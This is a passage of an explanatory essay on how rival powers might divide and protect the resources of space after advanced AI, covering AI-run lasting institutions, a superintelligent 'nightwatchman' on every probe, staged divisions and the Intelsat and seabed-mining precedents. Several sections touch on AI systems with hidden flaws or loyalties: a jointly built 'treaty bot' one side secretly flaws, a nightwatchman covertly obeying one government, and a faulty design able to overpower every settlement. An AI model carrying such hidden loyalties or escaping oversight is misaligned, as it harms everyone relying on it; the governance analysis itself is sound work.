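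These dates assume that the expansion keeps accelerating. If it does not, the protection might never arrive.

If cosmic expansion does eventually carry the parties out of each other's reach, no power shift can undo that separation, but they would have to wait a very long time for it. Probes at half light speed could reach the nearest large galaxies outside the Local Group in about 24 million years, and their group and the Local Group would then stay within range of each other for more than 5,000 times as long. Expansion can protect only parties that own whole groups, and even they would need something else to rely on for most of their history.

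### Promises that do not wear out

A party's sincerity could fill part of that gap by keeping $L$ large however strong the party became, but its successors may not share that sincerity. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this difficulty. They think it would allow people to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

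The argument begins with storage. Parchment decays and scribes make mistakes, but a computer can keep many copies of a text and correct each one against the others. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given digit between checks, and that the errors are independent. The chance that a majority of copies is wrong is about 1 in 100,000 with 5 copies and about 1 in 10⁷³ with 101.

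People can disagree about what an agreement means even when its text survives, as the Colorado River states still do about the word "cause" in their compact. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest also preserving minds that understood the agreement when the parties signed it, either AI systems or digital copies of people. Later generations could switch them on again and ask how the agreement applied to a new case. This would help with honest confusion, but where the negotiators had chosen a vague word because they could not agree, their copies would presumably disagree too.

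The institution would also need AI systems to carry out its decisions. Unlike human officials, these systems could be restored regularly from a saved original and have several copies check every important decision, so that none drifted from its purpose. But somebody must first train a system that really has the intended purpose, because copying would also preserve any mistake in it.

Institutions of this kind keep $L$ from decaying but cannot do much about $p$. An incorruptible court with no weapons would still be at the mercy of whoever had them. Finnveden and his co-authors describe a lasting institution as one that most of the world's economic and military powers had set up and given the means to defend itself. It would survive later power shifts only if it was stronger than any party that emerged from them. Alternatively, each party could build the promise into its own AI systems, so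 that whichever became strongest would still want to keep it. The other parties would have to inspect those systems before the shift, while they could still object.

Guive discusses the "treaty bot", an AI system that the parties to an agreement design together to enforce it. One side might hide a flaw in it during construction, and a less sophisticated side might be unable to find it. Sharing the system's full contents does not solve this, because neural networks are hard to interpret even with full access to them.

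### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought published the most ambitious proposal of this kind on 26 August 2026. It develops the suggestion in the supplement to *AI 2040* that every probe carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman". The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property.

Ordinary punishment would come too late. If someone conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years and will need millions more to send a force. Each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences and leave punishing the conqueror to others. Empires on Earth have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. Trade has the same problem. If someone in the Andromeda galaxy broke a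 contract with a partner on Earth, the partner might keep paying for more than 2 million years before learning of it.

The nightwatchman would instead prevent violations on the spot. It would have to stay stronger than everyone else in its star system, so it would watch the growth of local industry and make sure any new superintelligence was either loyal to it or unable to interfere. No probe could leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. This would stop settlers from sending probes to other people's galaxies or burning up stars to win a race.

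Forethought would also give the nightwatchman two tasks that go beyond property, preventing suffering on an astronomical scale and stopping experiments that might destroy the universe. Such an experiment might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that anybody could ever trigger it deliberately at about 25 per cent. The nightwatchman might also enforce contracts between distant partners at their request, and perhaps collect taxes for public goods. The inhabitants would govern themselves in other matters.

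Of all the supports for an early division, a nightwatchman does the most to solve the commitment problem. Even if a colony became a thousand times richer than its neighbour, the nightwatchman would keep its chance of a successful attack near zero. The nightwatchman would also guard a galaxy that its rightful owner had not yet reached, which a defence advantage cannot do.

The order of departure matters. Suppose a rogue probe leaves at 90 per cent of light speed and a nightwatchman sets out 100 years later at 99 per cent. The nightwatchman would take 1,000 years to catch up, and by then the rogue may have copied itself in many star systems. If both travelled at the same speed, the nightwatchman would never catch up. Forethought suggests waiting to launch probes until people have chosen the rules carefully, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature, though it would exempt slow probes and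 ones that cannot copy themselves. Waiting 1,000 years would put about 3,000 galaxies out of reach.

### Changing the rules and switching off

A nightwatchman would accept new rules from legitimate authorities. If everybody voted for a new prohibition, the decision would go out to every star system. If somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all the nightwatchmen would learn what to look for. Forethought doubts that they would often need this second kind of update, since scientists should have found most such dangers before the first probes leave. Eventually the expansion of space will cut off the most distant settlements, and their nightwatchmen will have to follow the last rules they received.

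If the rules can be updated, anyone who could send a convincing order to every nightwatchman could change who owned the galaxies without fighting. Distant settlers could hardly check whether a vote held millions of years earlier had been honest. Rules that nobody could change would remove this danger but would make every early mistake permanent.

Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off after settlement was complete and the galaxies had drifted out of one another's reach. A disaster in one place could then no longer spread to the others. Most people who ever live might live after that point, so only a small fraction would have lived under surveillance. But suffering could still occur in any isolated galaxy. Property within each galaxy group or cluster would also need longer protection, because those galaxies never drift apart. Without nightwatchmen, the strongest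 owner in a cluster of a thousand galaxies could start taking its neighbours' stars.

### What its authors fear

Forethought lists several drawbacks, beginning with lock-in. The code could end moral progress if it forbids too much and is hard to change, but somebody will find a way around it if it forbids too little or is easy to change. Forethought argues that the proposal involves close to the least lock-in that could prevent a catastrophe, and less than alternatives such as having a wise AI make every important decision.

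A flaw shared by every copy would be worse than an ordinary software fault, because the nightwatchmen would be able to overpower every settlement in the universe. Forethought considers using many designs, but more designs make it more likely that at least one is faulty. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, independently of the others. If all the nightwatchmen share a single design, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all fail. With 100 designs, the chance that at least one design fails rises to 63 per cent, although on average only 1 per cent of star systems would be affected.

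Whether nightwatchmen should share a single design depends on what they are for. A single design is safer if one failure could destroy the universe, but variety is much better if the worst outcome is that someone steals a few galaxies. Forethought wants the expected number of failures over the whole future to be well below one. With 2 × 10²¹ stars to guard, each nightwatchman would need less than a 1 in 2 × 10²¹ chance of ever failing. An agreement that only protected property could work with far less reliable nightwatchmen. The parties could also put three different designs on each probe and let any two overrule the third. This would cut the chance of failure in a given system from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, provided that the faulty design could not defeat the other two.

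Surveillance would have to be extensive. A nightwatchman might need to inspect every large industrial site in its system and check what the computers there were doing, which some people would regard as a loss of freedom. Forethought hopes the nightwatchman could reserve the strictest monitoring for dangers such as vacuum decay and watch less closely for tax evasion. Forethought would not trust any present government with this power, since tools for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It thinks people will probably learn to build AI systems that provably enforce only a short list of rules. Without such strong guarantees, Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal.

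### Who designs the nightwatchman

A perfect guarantee would prove only that the nightwatchman follows its code. The person or government that writes the code would still decide who owns the universe. Forethought leaves open who should vote on the rules and how. Votes could be allocated per mind, which would favour whoever copied themselves fastest, or per galaxy, which would favour whoever already owned the most.

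An earlier proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, gives the clearest answer about who might build a nightwatchman. It proposes that the United States and China do so under a treaty, which would spare both an all-out race to superintelligence. The scenario assumes that developers can already build AI systems they can trust. The two rivals would check each other's work and reject any design that secretly favoured the other, but they would have less reason to look for flaws that harmed everyone else. As with the Treaty of Tordesillas, two powers would settle the division without the other 191 states, but this time they could enforce it.

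The design also has to be finished before one side pulls ahead. While neither the United States nor China knows who will win, each gains by handing enforcement to something neither controls. A government that already had the only superintelligence would have no such motive. It could refuse to give up enforcement, or it could build a nightwatchman that obeyed the government and call it neutral, and nobody else would be strong enough to insist on inspecting the code.

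## Binding everything now or deciding in stages

If rivals must agree on a nightwatchman's rules before either pulls ahead, they may have only a few years to write laws that will last for billions of years. Some people who want rules for space therefore want to leave most of the division undecided.

### The case against settling everything now

The people who sign an agreement could be wrong about what is valuable. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1750, and if the great powers had divided the galaxies then, their treaty would probably have protected slave ownership. Forethought considers it fortunate that no past government could make its laws permanent. MacAskill, also writing for Forethought, thinks nobody is wise enough yet to decide what rights AI systems should have or how to use the resources of space.

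A permanent division of ownership does less damage than a permanent rule about use, because owners who change their minds can put their galaxies to better use. But it fixes who the owners are. If the signatories wrongly treat some class of minds as equipment, those minds start with nothing, and correcting the mistake later means taking property from existing owners. People who do not exist yet also have no say in the division, although they may eventually outnumber the original owners.

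A known cut-off date also changes how people behave before it. If everyone expects to keep whatever they hold on the day superintelligence arrives, they have reason to hold as much as possible that day. Suppose a company with linear utility expects 1 per cent of the stock under a division by wealth. Skipping safety tests would double its share, but with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. Its expected share would rise to 1.8 per cent, so it skips the tests. Now suppose the division covers only a tenth of the stock, and the company will get 1 per cent of the rest unless there is a disaster. Skipping the tests would now give it an expected 0.99 per cent of the whole stock, slightly less than the 1 per cent it expects if it runs them, so it runs them.

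This is an objection to dividing by wealth more than to dividing early. Equal shares for everyone alive would give people much less reason to grab wealth beforehand, and setting the cut-off date in the past would prevent a race to do so. Leaving the division open may make the scramble worse, since whoever gains power first could influence every later round. If the company's doubled share carried over into those rounds, the company would go back to skipping the tests.

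### Delay, consent and expiry

MacAskill would start by putting off the settlement of space and any large-scale use of its resources. Governments could ban some uses outright, require multilateral approval for them, or rely on norms. The restrictions could also take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the Earth's. Governments hardly discuss the matter, presumably because they think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years.

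MacAskill would also add a clause to new space laws and treaties requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims anything there. The clause could exempt missions that others had verified as scientific. He expects little resistance, and he is probably right. But governments that accept the limit because they never expect to reach it haven't really committed to obeying it.

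Finally, he wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. If some minds think much faster than others, the term could be a fixed amount of computation instead. He cites as precedent a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Jefferson got the number from mortality tables, which showed that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years. After that, most of the people who had made a law would be dead. If medicine stops ageing, that calculation gives no expiry date, but under the same principle a new vote would still be due once people born later had become the majority.

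Madison replied in 1790 that if property laws had an expiry date, everything that depended on them would lose value as the date approached, and people who wanted to renew them would struggle violently with people who wanted to change them. Temporary ownership of stars would create a further problem, because an owner whose title runs out in 20 years has good reason to use up as much as possible before then.

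The effect of a temporary agreement depends greatly on what happens if the parties fail to renew it. If all titles lapse, the strongest party can refuse to renew and take what it likes. If the old terms stay in force, whoever they favour can block any change and so make the temporary agreement permanent.

MacAskill's successful example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies set it up in 1964 under interim agreements. These gave the Americans 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed them at least 50.5 per cent. In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later, which helped to bring the other countries in. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973, capping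 the American vote at 40 per cent.

The strongest member gave up power more or less on schedule, which is encouraging, but everyone had expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The Europeans could therefore gain by waiting, while the American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. Like the Americans, humans dealing with AI systems would have a strong bargaining position now and a weaker one later, so for them a promise to renegotiate is a concession.

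### Dividing in rounds

The supplement to *AI 2040* suggests distributing 10 per cent of the resources now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium, and so on. If each date is ten times as far away as the one before, the last tenth would be distributed 10 billion years from now. By Ord's figures, if no probe had left by the seventh round, 10 million years from now, only 0.2 per cent of the reachable galaxies would be lost, but the loss would reach 20 per cent by the ninth round and 80 per cent by the tenth. The later rounds therefore work only if somebody sends probes ahead to hold galaxies that have no owner yet.

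One critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue would divide space by distance instead. Everything within 1,000 light years would get owners now, and a future competition or civic process would assign each further 1,000-light-year shell. Each round would give people a chance to fix what went wrong in the last one.

Dividing space in rounds of 1,000 light years would settle very little at the start. The first round would cover roughly 10 million of the about 2 × 10²¹ stars in the reachable universe, or one star for every 800 people. Reaching the limit would take 16.5 million rounds, and the number of stars in each would vary enormously. Between the Milky Way and the Andromeda galaxy, more than 2,000 consecutive rounds would cover little besides dwarf galaxies and stray stars.

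Working outwards also leaves the farthest galaxies until last, even though the expansion of space puts them out of reach first. Starting with them would waste less, but people need nearby material first, if only to build the probes.

The winners of one round could use their winnings to win the next, and the critic accepts that later contests would need some adjustment to stay fair.

### What waiting costs a party in decline

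Suppose a party would get 50 per cent of everything if the parties settled the division for good today, but only 3 per cent if they settled it after a rival had pulled ahead. That 3 per cent is the limit calculated earlier for a rival with a 99 per cent chance of winning a war. Now suppose the parties split a tenth of the stock evenly at once, in a way nobody can undo, and leave the other nine-tenths open. The declining party ends up with

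$$0.10 \times 50\% + 0.90 \times 3\% = 7.7\%$$

It could instead accept a promise of half of everything. If the rival keeps the promise with probability $q$, and the party falls back to 3 per cent otherwise, its expected share is $50q + 3(1-q)$ per cent. That beats 7.7 per cent only if $q$ is above 10 per cent, which is exactly the portion that the parties could deliver at once. In general, if they can deliver a portion $d$ now,

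$$0.5q + 0.03(1-q) > 0.5d + 0.03(1-d) \quad \text{only if} \quad q > d$$

The 50 and the 3 cancel out. As long as the party would do better by settling today than later, a promise covering everything is worth more than partial delivery only if the probability that the rival keeps the promise is greater than the fraction that can be delivered now.

This holds for a party with linear utility. With logarithmic utility, the party prefers the certainty of delivery and needs a much more reliable promise before it will give that up:

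| Portion delivered now | Party's final share | Reliability needed, linear | Reliability needed, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 7.7% | 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 14.8% | 25% | 57% |
| 50% | 26.5% | 50% | 77% |

The parties can also do both. If they deliver a tenth now and add a promise about the rest that has a 10 per cent chance of holding, the declining party can expect 11.9 per cent, more than it gets from either alone. They have to choose between the two only if delivery weakens the promise, for instance because the stronger party then considers its obligation met, or if they object to settling everything so early.

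But delivering a tenth would not keep the declining party at peace. Suppose the two sides are still evenly matched and fighting would lose each of them a tenth of what they were fighting over. The declining party could expect 40 per cent of the undivided nine-tenths from a war now, against 3 per cent from waiting, and it would keep the delivered portion either way. A large undivided remainder therefore gives it a strong motive for a preventive war, which only a believable promise about the remainder could remove.

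### What irrevocable delivery could mean

Delivering resources requires putting them where a stronger party cannot profitably take them back. A deed to a galaxy does not do this, since anyone strong enough to take the galaxy can ignore the deed.

Letting the weaker party launch its probes first comes closest. If there is a highest safe speed and those probes travel at it, no later probe can overtake them. Otherwise, a slightly faster rival could eventually catch up. If the weaker party's probes had a 100-year head start at 99 per cent of light speed, a rival's at 99.9 per cent would catch up after about 11,000 years, so the head start would secure only targets within about 11,000 light years. The settlers must also have defences ready before the rival's probes arrive.

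The most distant galaxies are the easiest to deliver in this sense. In roughly 500 million years, no new launch from the Milky Way will be able to reach a galaxy that is now 16 billion light years away, although a settlement closer to it could still attack. The solar system is the hardest to deliver, because everybody starts there and nobody can move out of range.

The parties could also give the weaker side means of defence, such as factories, sensors and AI systems that only it controls. That would directly lower the stronger side's chance of winning a war. The stronger side might refuse, because much of this equipment could also be used to attack.

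The share that anyone can deliver, $d$, depends on the date. In 2026 nobody can hand over even a distant asteroid, so $d$ is practically zero and almost any promise is better than waiting for delivery. At technological maturity $d$ could be close to 100 per cent, because the parties could launch probes towards every reachable star in a fairly short time. The dangerous case is a shift in power before the probes exist, when the weaker party can get only a promise.

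Irrevocable delivery also gives up everything MacAskill hopes to gain from delay. If the parties discover a year after launch that they left somebody out, they can't correct the division because the new owners will already be on their way.

### A minimum, with the rest left open

The parties could guarantee each other a minimum share now and leave the rest to be divided later, by people who know more. With two parties and a minimum of 1 per cent each, 98 per cent would remain undivided. With 100 parties, the same minimum would use up the whole stock, so the guarantee has to shrink as the number of parties grows.

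The right minimum is hard to find. In the example, the declining party could get 3 per cent later through its own bargaining power. A 1 per cent minimum would add nothing, and a 10 per cent minimum would give the rival a reason to break it. A minimum matters only if it exceeds what a party could hold by its own strength, and then it depends on something other than that strength, such as the rival's honesty or its fear of being robbed next. That fear protects small holdings much better than large ones.

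A small minimum is therefore mainly insurance against a worse shift in power than anyone expected. If the rival had a 99.99 per cent chance of winning a nearly costless war, bargaining would leave the weaker party with about 0.02 per cent. A 1 per cent minimum that still held would be 50 times as large, which is between five and six doublings. A party with logarithmic utility would value that greatly, but a party with linear utility would have little reason to care, because it would gain less than a hundredth of the stock.

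Resources left undivided also need a binding agreement, because everyone has to promise not to take them. In Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests pushing for an interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty that makes "seizers keepers" clearly illegal. Without some such ban, if 98 per cent of the universe is left open, whoever gets there first could take it.

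But a ban may be harder to uphold than a division. A leading power that broke a division would risk its own recognised share, whereas one that broke a ban would risk only its minimum and could gain nearly everything. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also warns that a long delay might require more agreement than countries can reach, in which case it could be better to allocate property in advance. MacAskill would likewise like somebody to work out a good way of allocating space resources beforehand, in case they become so valuable that the present rules break down. Drafting a full division now, without adopting it, would take very little effort and would not lock anything in.

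### Rules for a seabed nobody had mined

Governments have already tried to share out a resource before anyone could use it. Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the deep ocean floor, far beyond national waters, and in the 1970s many people expected companies to start collecting them soon. Part XI of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, completed in 1982, therefore declared the international seabed and its minerals the common heritage of mankind. No state could claim any part of it, and a new International Seabed Authority would control the mining.

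Part XI's rules were ambitious. They limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Mining companies had to make their technology available to developing countries and to the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. Member states had to pay for the Enterprise's first mine. The treaty also used a form of cut-and-choose, in which each applicant had to divide its proposed area into two parts of equal estimated value and the Authority chose which one to reserve for the Enterprise and developing countries.

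Part XI also required a conference to review the system fifteen years after commercial production began, and three-quarters of the members could eventually impose amendments on the rest. President Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, and this power to amend was among the American objections. A promise to reopen the terms had attracted members to Intelsat because they expected to gain influence, but in Part XI it helped to drive away the United States, the most powerful country, which expected others to outvote it.

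The UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994) rewrote the bargain less than four months before the convention came into force. It cancelled the production limits, the review conference, the compulsory transfer of technology and the duty to fund the Enterprise's mine, citing political and economic changes that made a re-evaluation necessary. It also reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the world's largest economy, if that country wanted one. It kept the principle of common heritage and the reserved areas.

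Because nobody had started commercial mining, the negotiators could make these changes without taking a mine from anyone. That is a point in favour of early rules, since mistakes are easy to fix before the resource comes into use. But setting the terms early did not protect the developing countries. They lost most of what they had been promised in the 1982 text, because the system depended more on the industrial states than those states did on it.

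In 2026 there is still no commercial mining, and the rules for it are unfinished. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Authority has 172 member states, and 46 countries want a moratorium or a pause. Some delegates also doubt that mining would earn the Authority enough money to be worth sharing. The Authority had earlier given assurances that it would complete the rules by the end of the year, but observers cited in Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) said they remain far from finished.

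The United States never joined. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with subsidiaries that hold exploration contracts from the Authority, then applied for American permits through another subsidiary. Greenpeace alleges that those applications used data gathered under the Authority's contracts.

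Two of the company's subsidiaries sued the Authority when it began asking whether its contractors were meeting their obligations. These are the first contentious cases before the Law of the Sea tribunal's seabed chamber (EJIL: Talk!, *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind*, 2026). The chamber's orders of 18 July 2026 leave the main dispute undecided.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration has certified the company's exploration application, the step before granting a licence. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

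This case shows how an early division can fail to bind the party most able to ignore it. It cannot show whether signatories keep their word, because the United States never made a promise to break. The rule against unilateral mining faced little pressure for four decades while nobody could make money by breaking it. Under the formula for a growing economy, we would expect the same pattern from an unreliable promise.

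Simple prohibitions may bind more parties than rules about sharing do. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that duties to prevent pollution are customary international law, so they bind even a country outside the convention, and that they are separate from the bargain over who gets the minerals. If that is right, a ban on burning up stars or wrecking a neighbour's galaxy might also bind parties who never accepted the division.

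On 9 November, The Metals Company said it expected the US to decide on both its exploration licence and its commercial mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).
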